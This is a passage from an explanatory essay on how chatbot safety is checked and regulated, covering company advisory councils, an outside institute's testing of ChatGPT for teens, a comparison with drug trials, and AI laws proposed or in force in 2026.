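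A warning with a 5 percent chance of being right is enough to justify a check if the harm would cost 20 times as much as the check. This supports frequent, inexpensive checks, but not cancelling a product whenever someone objects. Caution can also do damage, since a company that frightened distressed users away from a chatbot might leave some with nobody to talk to.

### Experts on the company's payroll

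A company that chooses its advisers can choose agreeable ones, and advisers who want to keep their positions may soften what they say. OpenAI's council still objected strongly over erotica, but that is only one case, and the public might never have heard of it without a leak. Fixed terms, pay through an independent body and a right to publish would help.

Outsiders who can test a product without the company's permission are a useful check on those who need it. Before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute sent the chatbot more than 4,000 prompts. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children and technology. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that the chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play. But when testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered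 eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, no alert reached the parent. OpenAI had earlier consulted its experts about the wording of such alerts, but better wording doesn't help parents who never receive them. Testers with ordinary accounts can find failures like this, but only the company can count how often they happen to real teenagers.

### How drug trials differ

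A new drug goes through laboratory tests, then trials on a few dozen people, a few hundred and, in many cases, a few thousand. A regulator can then refuse to approve it. Researchers must state beforehand what they will measure, and patients must consent. The procedure for the memory feature is modeled on most of this process, but no regulator can block the feature.

Copying the whole system would suit chatbots badly. A drug stays the same after approval, whereas a chatbot may change several times a year, and Tessa showed how little a sound trial of one version reveals about the next. Drug trials are also too small to find rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000:

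highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1 percent

An AI company can observe hundreds of thousands of people at once, but only through their messages, while a doctor in a drug trial examines the patient. The part of drug regulation most worth copying is that someone other than the manufacturer sees all the results.

### Proposals and rules at the end of 2026

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law for the most advanced AI companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside each company. Governments could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. He writes that the White House, in an agreement on superintelligence, has backed similar evaluators across the industry. David Sacks, an adviser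 to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company would shape the rules to suit itself. The objection has some merit, since large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, but the audits could still be useful.

The plan could also miss dangers like the one Østergaard warned about. In his September essay, Amodei stresses loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. Evaluators chosen to assess those dangers could spend a year inside a company without asking how its chatbot affects someone with mania. Requiring some of them to be clinicians, with access to the results of limited releases, would cost little.

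Existing laws leave a similar gap. The European Union's AI Act requires risk and impact assessments for uses it classes as high-risk, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself. California's 2025 law on advanced models defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition would not cover a chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time.

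Another California law from 2025 does cover companion chatbots. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred someone to a crisis service. That number could rise because more users are in distress or because the software has become better at detecting it, so the state will also need to know how many people used each chatbot and how accurately it detects distress.
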